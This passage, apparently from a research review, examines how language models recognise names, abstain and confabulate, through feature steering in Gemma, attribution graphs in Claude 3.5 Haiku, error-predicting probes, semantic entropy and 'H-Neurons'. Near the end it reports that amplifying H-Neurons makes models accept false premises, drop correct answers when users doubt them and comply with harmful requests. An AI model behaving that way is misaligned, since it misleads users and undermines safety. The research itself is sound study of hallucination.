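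Steering with the known-entity feature had a much weaker effect, reducing abstention only slightly. It did work in individual cases. When Ferrando and colleagues asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the model at first responded that it had no access to such information. With the feature turned up, it described him as a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. If confabulations come from a failed check, a false signal of recognition should regularly produce answers like this one, but in Gemma 2 2B it did so only some of the time.

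The effect of adding the unknown-entity direction depends on its strength. Without steering, the model said that Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player it did not know, was born in Berlin. At a strength of 100, it still answered "Germany". From 200 to 400, it abstained. At 500 it began describing him as a soccer player, and from 700 upwards its replies started to contain stray characters and odd requests. The main experiments used strengths between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector.

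### How recognition affects recall

The features also influence how the model looks up facts. In Gemma 2 2B, two attention heads in layers 18 and 20 help extract attributes from the name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the words they promote include "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. At the point where the model must answer, these heads put more weight on a known name than on an unknown one.

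Since a head's key comes from the vector at the name, changing that vector should change the weight. The researchers tested this by steering at the name's last token. The unknown-entity feature made the heads attend less to the name, even when the name was a famous one, and the known-entity feature made them attend more to unknown names. They compared each effect with the effects of ten random features:

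| Model | Known-entity feature raised attention more than the random feature | Unknown-entity feature lowered attention more than the random feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 comparisons | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Only the top unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B clearly failed, though the model's second-ranked feature passed nine of its ten comparisons.

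When the model pays less attention to the name, less information about the subject reaches the position where the model answers. The relation heads could still promote cities in answer to a question about a birthplace, so the model will say "I don't know" only if something also makes that reply more likely than a guess.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. It leaned towards "yes" even for names it knew nothing about. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made "yes" less likely for known names, and steering with the known-entity feature made it slightly more likely for unknown ones. The model's answers about its own knowledge therefore depend a little on these features, but they are a poor guide to what the features show.

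### Why the base model matters

Gemma Scope's autoencoders learned their features from the base model as it processed ordinary text, and the researchers chose the two features by how the base model completed sentences. Yet the same features also changed how often the chat model abstained. Pretraining rarely rewards abstaining, so the model probably learned to recognise names for another reason. Recognising names likely helps with prediction, since text about a famous player continues differently from text about an obscure one. According to Google's technical report, Gemma 2's later training included examples that encourage the model to decline when it might otherwise make something up. Ferrando's group concludes that this training used an existing recognition mechanism. Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where recognising a name suppresses a default tendency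 to decline.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. They measured how far the activations at the end of each question lay along a direction that favours cautious openings like "Unfortunately". Activations for real things lay further along this direction in the base model, while those for invented things lay further along it in the chat model. The direction had hardly changed between the two versions. The sample is small, but the result fits the view that chat training connected unfamiliar names to cautious replies, and that a base model can register an unfamiliar name and still guess.

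### A feature that predicts wrong answers

A model that recognises a name may still be unable to answer a particular question about it. Ferrando's group therefore searched separately for features that differ between right and wrong answers. They used Gemma 2B IT, an earlier and smaller chat model, and excluded the questions it declined to answer. This removed basketball players altogether, because the model declined nearly every question about them. The group read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer began, and looked for the features whose average activity differed most between questions the model then answered correctly and those it got wrong.

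The best feature separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out questions. In ordinary web text, the same feature is active in passages about things nobody has disclosed or established, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" or a game whose platforms are still "TBA". It seems to represent the general idea that something is unknown, which the model also computes when it is about to make a mistake. An AUROC of 0.73 is well short of reliable, and probes trained directly on correct and incorrect answers are more commonly used for this purpose.

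### What happens at ordinary strength

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the main experiments on Gemma 2 2B and tested whether the two features still mattered at naturally occurring values. The basic findings held up. On 800 names from the original test set, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature did so with an AUROC of 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention on 400 new questions from 33% to 79%. The original study had detected abstention by searching replies for stock phrases, a method that would have put the steered rate at 92%. Part of the near-100% figure therefore came from miscounting other replies as abstentions.

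Without steering, the unknown-entity feature is typically about 5 and rarely exceeds 16. The published steering raises it to about 118, nearly four times the highest value that Che and Li saw in 400 unedited questions. When they set the feature to 15.5 at the name, a high but natural value, abstention rose from 37.0% to 38.5%, which could easily be chance. Setting it to 118 at the same token raised abstention to 49%.

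They also paired 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones and swapped the features' values between the two. The model abstained about 28 percentage points more often on the unknown names. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown name to the known one reproduced 12% of that difference, and copying in the opposite direction removed 7%. The figures for the known-entity feature were 5% and 20%. None of these four copying effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

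A difference in scope may explain why these results seem to contradict the original removal test, in which abstention dropped sharply. Che and Li changed one token in one layer, while Ferrando's group removed the direction from the whole model. A local test can miss a signal that the model also carries elsewhere, as Che and Li's control experiment shows. They tested a direction that makes the model refuse when told to. Removing it at one point lowered refusal by 6 percentage points, while removing it everywhere lowered refusal by 45.

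Using a single feature may be the larger problem. Che and Li repeated the swaps with a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value for an unknown name into a question about a known one reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstention. This is strong evidence that familiarity at its ordinary strength can make this model abstain. Removing the value had little effect (7%), perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, removal had the larger effect (61%, compared with 27% for copying).

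Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy was 11 percentage points higher when questions used the common name for something, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". When Che and Li copied the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one, they reproduced almost all of this gain. When they copied only the known-entity feature's value, they reproduced none of it. The feature is a good indicator that the model recognises a name, but the later layers evidently use much more than this one feature.

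Its effects also appear weaker in larger models. Ferrando's group saw smaller changes in abstention in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2B model, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce abstention at all. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B. The best one was again near the middle layers and had an AUROC of 0.81, not significantly different from a simple probe's 0.89. According to Che and Li, steering with that feature did not improve the model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. So the signal is still present in a model ten times the size, but there is less evidence that a single feature controls the model's behaviour.

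### Degrees of familiarity

Most names fall somewhere between well known and unknown to a model. Galeone and colleagues found that one attention head in Gemma 2 2B separated common real names from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.993, almost as well as several of their methods separated real names from invented ones. An internal signal that tracked how well the model knows a name would be more useful for a check than one that only detected invented names.

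Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models, on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. He measured how activity was spread across MLP units before the model began its answer. These measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 at every size. But recognising a name did not ensure that a model could answer accurately about the person. When asked about 42 famous athletes, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave no fully correct answers, and the largest, with 11 billion, gave 19.

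Even the smallest model scored so high that the comparison was too easy to show any gradation. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) built a harder set of 1,200 real Polish names, spread evenly over ten levels of popularity measured by Wikipedia page views, plus 240 invented ones. He trained a probe on each of twelve models to tell the most popular names from the invented ones, then checked whether each probe's scores also ranked the real names by popularity. He measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

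The result depended on the models' training data. In Bielik and PLLuM, two families trained heavily on Polish, the average correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, which are multilingual, it never exceeded 0.11, and making Qwen3 eight times larger barely changed it. Brzezinka also tested the versions of two PLLuM models from before their extra Polish training. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other after that training. Training on more text about the names in question therefore seems to give models a finer-grained signal of familiarity, though four model families are a small sample to generalise from.

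In the largest Bielik model, the share of correct answers rose with the signal, from 6% for the least popular names to 68% for the most popular. Popularity could explain both increases, but in the two models where Brzezinka checked this, the familiarity score still helped predict errors after he controlled for page views.

These probes may partly be detecting how a name is spelled. In the largest model of each family, the probe distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93, but a classifier given only the letters reached 0.79. Galeone's group found something similar with invented places and facts. The length of the name's input vector, before any layer had run, was enough to classify 83% of their cases correctly. Tests that use made-up names can therefore overstate how well a model recognises real ones.

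### Other languages and stronger steering

If the signal depends on the name, the language of the rest of the question should not matter. Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English questions about the same people and places, and vice versa. Across six Bielik and Gemma 4 models, the probes kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC. On names that were not in the probes' training data, they still kept 98% to 100% in the Bielik models, but only 74% to 93% in the two Gemma 4 models. The names stayed in their Polish form throughout, so the experiment shows that the signal survives a change in the wording around a name, but not that a model recognises the same person under a foreign spelling.

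Of the four models that Brzezinka tested for abstention, only Gemma-4-12B ever abstained, and he used it for a steering experiment on athletes. He took the average difference between its activations for famous athletes and for obscure or invented ones, then added multiples of that difference in a single layer. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered abstention on obscure or invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote a fluent biography for every one of them. Steering with the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B never had nearly as large an effect. Brzezinka's pushes were also much smaller than those of Ferrando's group. By his formula, they were about 13% of the length of the residual stream vector towards "familiar" and 39% towards "unfamiliar". Random directions of the same size produced garbled text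 and no abstentions.

This familiarity direction differed from the direction for declining. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was −0.14. Galeone's group had found a value similarly close to 0, 0.12, in Gemma 2 2B, and argued from it that detecting an invented name and declining to answer are separate computations. Brzezinka's result shows that a low cosine does not rule out a causal link, because later layers can turn a signal along one direction into an effect along another.

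His experiment also doesn't show that the model's own sense of familiarity decides whether it abstains. He added the direction at every position, including while the model was writing its answer, and tested it on the same 42 athletes of each kind that he had used to compute it. Brzezinka notes that adding the direction only at the prompt positions, and testing it on different athletes, would give stronger evidence.

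## How does recognising a name switch off "I don't know"?

Steering can show that a sense of familiarity affects abstention, but not how it does so when nobody intervenes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They concluded that the model declines to answer questions by default and that recognising a name switches this default off. On their account, some confabulations happen because a familiar name switches off the default even though the model does not know the answer.

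### What an attribution graph shows

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that led a model to produce one token. A diagram of individual neurons would be nearly unreadable, because most neurons take part in many unrelated tasks. In the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using features. A transcoder imitates a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model. Each feature in the cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

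For a given prompt, the graph shows how strongly each active feature pushed later features up or down. The influence of feature s on feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, and the total input to t is the sum of all such influences:

hₜ = Σ aₛwₛₜ

Feature t is active only if hₜ exceeds a threshold. A negative weight from feature s to feature t means that s inhibits t. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group features with similar meanings by hand.

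The method takes the model's attention weights as given, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. The transcoder also reproduces the MLPs imperfectly, and the graph includes "error nodes" that nobody can interpret to account for the difference. Even a transcoder that reproduced every output might compute them differently from the model. A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing features in the real model.

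Graphs have another limitation that matters particularly for abstention. They normally include only active features, but a model may answer a question because a feature that would have stopped it is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues use this case as their example. To find the inactive features, they compared questions about a known and an unknown person and looked for features that were active for at least one of the two. This method works only if researchers already suspect where to look.

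Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they describe as a biased sample that proves certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts.

### The default and what suppresses it

The main example is the question of which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. The model guessed pickleball as a base model but apologised in a chat.

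The graph for the first word of the apology contains two competing pathways. In one, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport. The other is stronger and pushes it towards "I", the start of "I apologize". The stronger pathway centres on a group that the researchers call "can't answer" features, which are active when an assistant questions the premise of a question or says it has too little information to reply.

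Two kinds of features switch them on. The first kind responds to the chat format itself, whatever the user has asked, which is why the researchers describe abstention as the default. The second kind are "unknown name" features. The tokens of Batkin's name activate these, as does a general feature for first names. The researchers named them for their role in the graph, but they are active on last names generally. The model seems to treat any name as unfamiliar until something else in the network indicates otherwise.

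When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which resemble the known-entity feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2. Both the Jordan features and this group inhibit the "can't answer" features. As a result, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups are at 10% or less of their level on the Batkin question, and the model answers "Basketball".

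As an example with invented numbers, suppose the "can't answer" features become active when their total input exceeds 1, and the chat format contributes 4. For Batkin, the unknown-name features add 3 and the known-answer features subtract 1. The total is 6, so the model declines to answer. For Jordan, the unknown-name features add nothing and the known-answer features subtract 6. The total is −2, so the "can't answer" features stay inactive and the pathway that names a sport determines the answer.

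A model can learn features for people who appear often in its training text, but it cannot learn a separate feature for every name it has never seen. If abstention is the default, it doesn't need to, because a name that activates none of the learned features leaves that default in place.

The circuit would also explain the difference between the two replies about Batkin. A prompt without the chat format lacks the main input to the "can't answer" features, so little opposes a guess. The graph for Jordan suggests that the guess comes from a pathway that responds to the word "sport" by promoting sports in general. In that graph, this pathway and another that depends on Jordan both support "Basketball". Only the general pathway is available for Batkin.

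### Changing the features

If this account is right, changing the features should turn abstention into a guess and a correct answer into abstention. The researchers multiplied the activity of each group, or pushed it below zero, and recorded the most likely first word of the reply. The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* give these results:

| Question | Change to the features | Most likely replies |
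|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Start of an apology, 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known answer, +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, start of an apology 9% |
| Batkin | Can't answer, −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | Unknown name, −20× | Chess 88% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Can't answer, +20× | Start of an apology 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | Known answer, −20× | An opening that led to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", 91% |
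| Jordan | Unknown name, +20× | Basketball 99% |

Most of the changes had the predicted effect. Activating the known-answer features gave the model no new information about Batkin, but the model named a sport anyway. The researchers describe its choice as seemingly random, though chess came first in all three experiments. The model may have a default guess that appears whenever nothing suppresses it. Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan question had mixed results. The model sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, but it also produced "Playoffs".

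The last row contradicts the prediction. Activating the unknown-name features should have made the model decline to answer about Jordan, but the "can't answer" features stayed at 8% of their Batkin level and the answer hardly changed. Stronger activation broke the model before it abstained. In Gemma 2, by contrast, steering with the unknown-entity feature was enough to stop the model from answering a question about LeBron James. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, activating the unknown-name features does not produce an abstention even though inhibiting them helps to remove one, so their role is less simple than the graph implies.

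Because the changes were also far stronger than the features' normal activity, the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism. Nobody has published a test of these features at natural strength, like Che and Li's for Gemma 2, so it is unclear how much of the model's normal abstention depends on this circuit.

### When a familiar name misleads the model

The researchers had caused all of these errors. To see whether the same circuit was involved in a natural error, they asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The guess is plausible, since Karpathy works in the same field, but the researchers wanted to explain why the model guessed at all.

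For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a co-author of the paper. The model's reply was an apology for not being able to confidently name one of his papers. The graph looked much like the one for Batkin, with the "can't answer" features active and the known-answer features inactive.

The researchers then activated the known-answer features. At five times their reference level, the model described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers, but still declined to give a title. At fifteen times, it invented a career for him as an American author and a publication called "The Batson Principle", which it said was about ethical decision-making in business.

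On the Karpathy question, several of the known-answer features were active without any intervention, though only weakly compared with the Jordan question, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly inhibited the known-answer features, activity in those two groups rose from at most 16% of its reference level to 57% and 80%, and the model eventually declined to name a paper.

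Lindsey and colleagues call this a "misfire". The model recognises Karpathy's name, which activates features that normally accompany a known answer. These features switch off the default "I don't know" response, even though the model cannot reliably name one of his papers, and the model then produces the most plausible title it can. In the terms of the failed-check hypothesis, the model has a check, but it responds to whether the name is familiar rather than whether the model knows the answer.

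The Batson experiment shows that activating the known-answer features can cause a confabulation. The Karpathy experiment shows that strongly inhibiting them can prevent an error, but this does not prove that their natural activity caused the error. Inhibiting the same features also disrupted the model's correct answer about Jordan, so it would probably disrupt a wrong answer too, whatever had caused it.

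The known-answer features reached 28% of their Jordan activity level on the Batkin question, which the model declined to answer, but no more than 16% on the Karpathy question, which it answered. If the two figures use the same scale, these features alone cannot have determined whether the model abstained. Features specific to Karpathy may have helped to inhibit the default directly, as the features specific to Jordan did.

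A longer reply about Karpathy in the paper's figures, apparently from the unmodified model, further complicates the example. After naming the wrong paper, the model added that other people were the main authors and that the work predated Karpathy's time at Stanford. It then named "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. The model could recall a correct answer but gave a wrong one first. So the known-answer features were not entirely mistaken, and the error may have come from recall as much as from the check on whether the model knew an answer.

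Once abstention was restored, the model said that Karpathy had written many influential papers and asked which area the user had in mind, but it did not admit ignorance. A better test of the misfire account would ask many questions about famous people, each about a fact that the model cannot produce under any prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about how much self-knowledge the circuit involves. It may reflect some awareness of what the model knows, or only a guess about what the model is likely to know, based on who the question is about. They also do not explain every false answer as a misfire. Elsewhere in the paper, they classify an invented cosine value as bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

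### Evidence from other models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's parameters, so they have looked for similar mechanisms in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for building attribution graphs of such models. A few months later, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, reported that several teams had reimplemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings. For example, they saw Gemma 2 2B use "Texas" as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin, the state capital. Their examples concern reasoning, grammar, spelling and numbers, so they support the method more than the account of abstention.

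The collaboration also points out that a graph records how a model handled one prompt, not a general procedure. The Batkin graph shows how the model came to decline one question. Researchers would have to compare graphs for many questions to establish a general rule for unfamiliar names. The tools have since improved, and by 2026 Neuronpedia, a website that hosts them, offered a version that also traces attention.

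The recognition half of the circuit has the most support. Besides Ferrando's work, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an informal study on the Effective Altruism Forum, used transcoders to find features, spread over layers 4 to 10, that respond to recognised names across languages. The study also found an error that recognition did not prevent, in which the model, working in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

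Brzezinka provides some evidence about the link between recognition and abstention in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Without steering, the model declined to answer about some famous athletes, mostly those with lower internal familiarity scores. The score separated declined from answered cases with an AUROC of 0.955. We would expect this from the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku if weaker recognition suppressed the default less. But the score hardly distinguished the two outcomes among obscure and invented athletes (AUROC about 0.6).

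For those athletes, signals in later layers predicted abstention far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Brzezinka extracted a direction for abstention from one of these layers. Pushing against it reduced the share of questions about invented athletes that the model declined from 64% to 31%. Pushing towards abstention had no effect on answers about famous athletes. Much as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiarity signal appears in the middle of the network and a signal closer to "can't answer" appears later. However, Brzezinka did not trace the connection between the two signals, and his results do not show whether Gemma-4-12B abstains by default or only when it detects an unfamiliar name.

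Galeone and colleagues found a small model whose behaviour looks more like a default. In a small test, Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about invented things but still answered questions about real ones. When they pushed its activations away from cautious replies, it made up answers to 80% of the questions about invented things, without any harm to its answers about real ones. Some signal that separates real from invented must therefore reach the output. The researchers could not find how it gets there, because the direction they used to detect invented things was almost unrelated to the one that controlled abstention. Gemma 2 2B had a similar arrangement of directions but made up answers to about 70% of questions about invented things.

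Many models show no sign of refusing by default. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well language models recognise people, divides the models it tests into those that often answer "unknown" and "fluent hallucinators" that always write a confident biography. The three other models in Brzezinka's abstention test behaved like the fluent hallucinators, although their activations distinguished real names from invented ones. If such a model has no default refusal, a familiar name has nothing to switch off, and the misfire account cannot explain what the model makes up.

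## Can a model's internal state predict that its answer will be wrong?

A model can recognise a person's name and still be unable to answer a particular question about them, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered wrongly about Andrej Karpathy's papers. Checking whether an answer is true would therefore require a signal about the answer as well as the name. Researchers can now predict many wrong answers from a model's activations, sometimes before it starts to answer. These predictions are much better than chance but miss many errors, and they often get worse on new kinds of question.

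### Early studies

In an early Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were correct as the training target. They then added an output to the model and trained the whole network to predict this fraction from the question alone. In the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, these estimates separated new trivia questions that the model usually got right from the others with an AUROC of 0.86.

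The estimates also depended on information in the prompt. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the estimate was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the model only on questions without accompanying text.

Because they retrained the whole model, their results show that a model can learn to estimate its own accuracy, but not what its activations contained before the retraining. A probe gives better evidence of that because it leaves the model unchanged. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, recorded activations while models read about 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". Their probe was a small neural network trained to tell true sentences from false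 ones on five topics and tested on the sixth. At the best layer, it classified 71% of sentences correctly for OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When they gave OPT a few labelled examples and had it judge the sentences itself, it classified only about 54% correctly.

The classifier was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written, reaching 64% at the best layer, or 71% after the researchers adjusted the threshold for calling a sentence true. They explain that a model can write a sentence that its own activations then indicate is false, because it cannot take back a token once it has written it. After "Tiztoutine has a population of", for example, it has to supply a number even if it never learned one. A signal that appears only at the end of the sentence comes too late to prevent the error.

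The strength of the signal also depends on where in the text researchers measure it. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that it is strongest at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral 7B Instruct had an AUROC of 0.85 at those words, compared with 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the end of the reply.

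They then sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. For some groups of questions, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over other ways of choosing. The gains were largest where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The activations can therefore distinguish a right answer from wrong ones that the model gives at least as often.

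Later researchers have extended this work to long answers and to individual neurons. They have also tested more carefully whether a probe trained on one kind of question works on another.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues look for ignorance in a model's answers rather than its internal state. They sample several answers to the same question and measure how much the meaning varies, which they call semantic entropy.

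Suppose a model answers the question about Tove Lindqvard's home town ten times. Five replies name Uppsala, three name Stockholm and two name Lund. Some of the Uppsala replies are a single word and others are full sentences, so comparing the wording would exaggerate the disagreement. A second language model therefore checks whether two answers imply each other, and if they do, they go in the same group. This gives three groups, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is

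H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Here that is

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

H would be 0 if all ten answers named the same town, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they named ten different towns. A system that uses this measure flags an answer as suspect when H is above a chosen threshold.

Sampling takes five to ten times as much computation per question. To avoid this, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations. For each training question, they generated one answer by always picking the most likely token, and saved the activations. They then sampled ten more answers, computed the entropy, labelled it high or low, and trained the probe to predict that label from the saved activations. The trained probe needs no extra answers,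 and nobody has to mark answers right or wrong to train it.

These probes detected wrong answers on new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, though not as well as repeated sampling did. Kossen's group suggests that they outperformed the correctness probes because the variation in a model's answers is a property of the model itself, while correctness also depends on facts about the world. The activations should therefore encode variation more directly than correctness.

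### Errors that a model repeats

No method based on disagreement between samples can detect an error that the model makes every time. Ten wrong answers of "Uppsala" have an entropy of 0, as do ten answers of "Paris" to a question about the capital of France.

Semantic entropy probes have the same weakness, because they are trained with a "low entropy" label on questions where the model gives the same wrong answer each time. A probe trained on correctness has the right label for these questions, but it can succeed only if the model's activations differ between consistent errors and consistent right answers.

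Orgad's group found some evidence that this difference is small. They sorted trivia questions by the pattern of the 30 sampled answers and trained probes to recognise each pattern. Across four models, the probes identified questions with more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the same wrong answer came up at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. The probes were trained to separate these questions from all the others, not just from those the model consistently got right, so the experiment does not directly compare consistent errors with consistent right answers.

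### Signals before the answer begins

To prevent a confabulation, a check has to act before the model produces an answer. Some information it could use is available by then. Kossen and colleagues could predict semantic entropy from activations at the last token of the question, and Ferrando's group found an "unknown" feature in Gemma, also at the end of the prompt.

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to predict whether Llama 2 7B's response would contain hallucinations, using the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Across 15 kinds of task, including question answering, translation and summarising, the network's average accuracy was 84%. This probably overstates its accuracy, because they labelled a response only if three automatic measures of quality agreed, which left out borderline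 cases. When they asked Llama 2 whether it could respond accurately, it almost always answered yes.

A probe that sees only the question may be measuring how hard the question is for any language model, not what this particular model knows. Kadavath's group tested this with two models that they had trained on different text, and compared their estimates on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly:

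| | Model A's average estimate | Model B's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only A got right | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Questions only B got right | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Each model's estimates were higher for the questions it could answer itself, so they reflect some knowledge specific to the model, but the difference was only five to seven percentage points. Ji's group also found a small difference when they used Mistral 7B's activations to predict Llama 2's errors. On question answering, these predictions were 81.0% accurate, compared with 82.6% for predictions from Llama 2's own activations.

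So most of what these early signals measure seems to be common to different models. A measure of general difficulty could still help predict wrong answers, since models are most likely to get hard questions wrong. It would fail when a model knows something obscure or lacks knowledge that most models have.

### Invented details in long answers

Chatbots often write several paragraphs that mix true and false details. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to score every token as a model writes it. The researchers had models write long answers on subjects such as medicine, famous people and court cases, with as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to label each name, date, citation or similar detail as supported or not. In a test with planted errors, it caught 81%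 of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the details that the researchers had left unchanged.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe detected invented details with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported details, the probe detected 65% of the invented ones. Adding small trainable components to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90, but these components alter the activations, so the linear probe alone is better evidence of what the original model computes.

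The probes mainly target details that do not exist or do not belong, so they can miss a false statement that links two real things. They still detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems fairly well, even though these contain no names or citations to check.

They also worked on text from other models. When one model read another's answer, the version with added components typically had an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the model that wrote the answer read it. Much of the signal therefore does not depend on which model wrote the text, and a model seems to process a doubtful detail in much the same way in either case.

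Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to decide when a model should abstain. The probe scored each token as the model answered short factual questions. If a score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with an abstention. Without this check, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The check raised the share of attempted answers that were correct, but reducing false answers substantially also removed about half of the correct ones. The activations thus contain enough information for a crude check, but the researchers, rather than the model, connected that information to abstention.

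### H-Neurons

Each MLP in a transformer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, in proportion to how active it is. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons whose activity predicts false answers.

They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. The ten wrong answers did not have to be the same, so this was not specifically a test of repeated errors. At the tokens of each answer, they measured each neuron's contribution:

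contribution = (length of the vector the neuron adds) / (length of the MLP's whole output)

They then trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that set most neurons' weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons, short for hallucination-associated neurons. These usually made up less than 0.1% of a model's neurons.

The classifier correctly classified 70% to 84% of new trivia answers across six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons got 56% to 68% right. The H-Neurons also predicted errors on biomedical questions, with 66% to 76% accuracy. On questions about invented things, accuracy was 72% to 97% in five of the models but only 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

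Next, the researchers multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors between 0 and 3. With higher factors, the models were generally more likely to:

- accept a false premise, for example by describing a cat's feathers
- repeat false information from the prompt
- abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it
- comply with harmful requests

Lower factors generally had the opposite effect, although some models' results fluctuated. Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user even at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model confabulates because this tendency pushes it to respond whether or not it has an answer. But none of the four tests measures how often a model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions.

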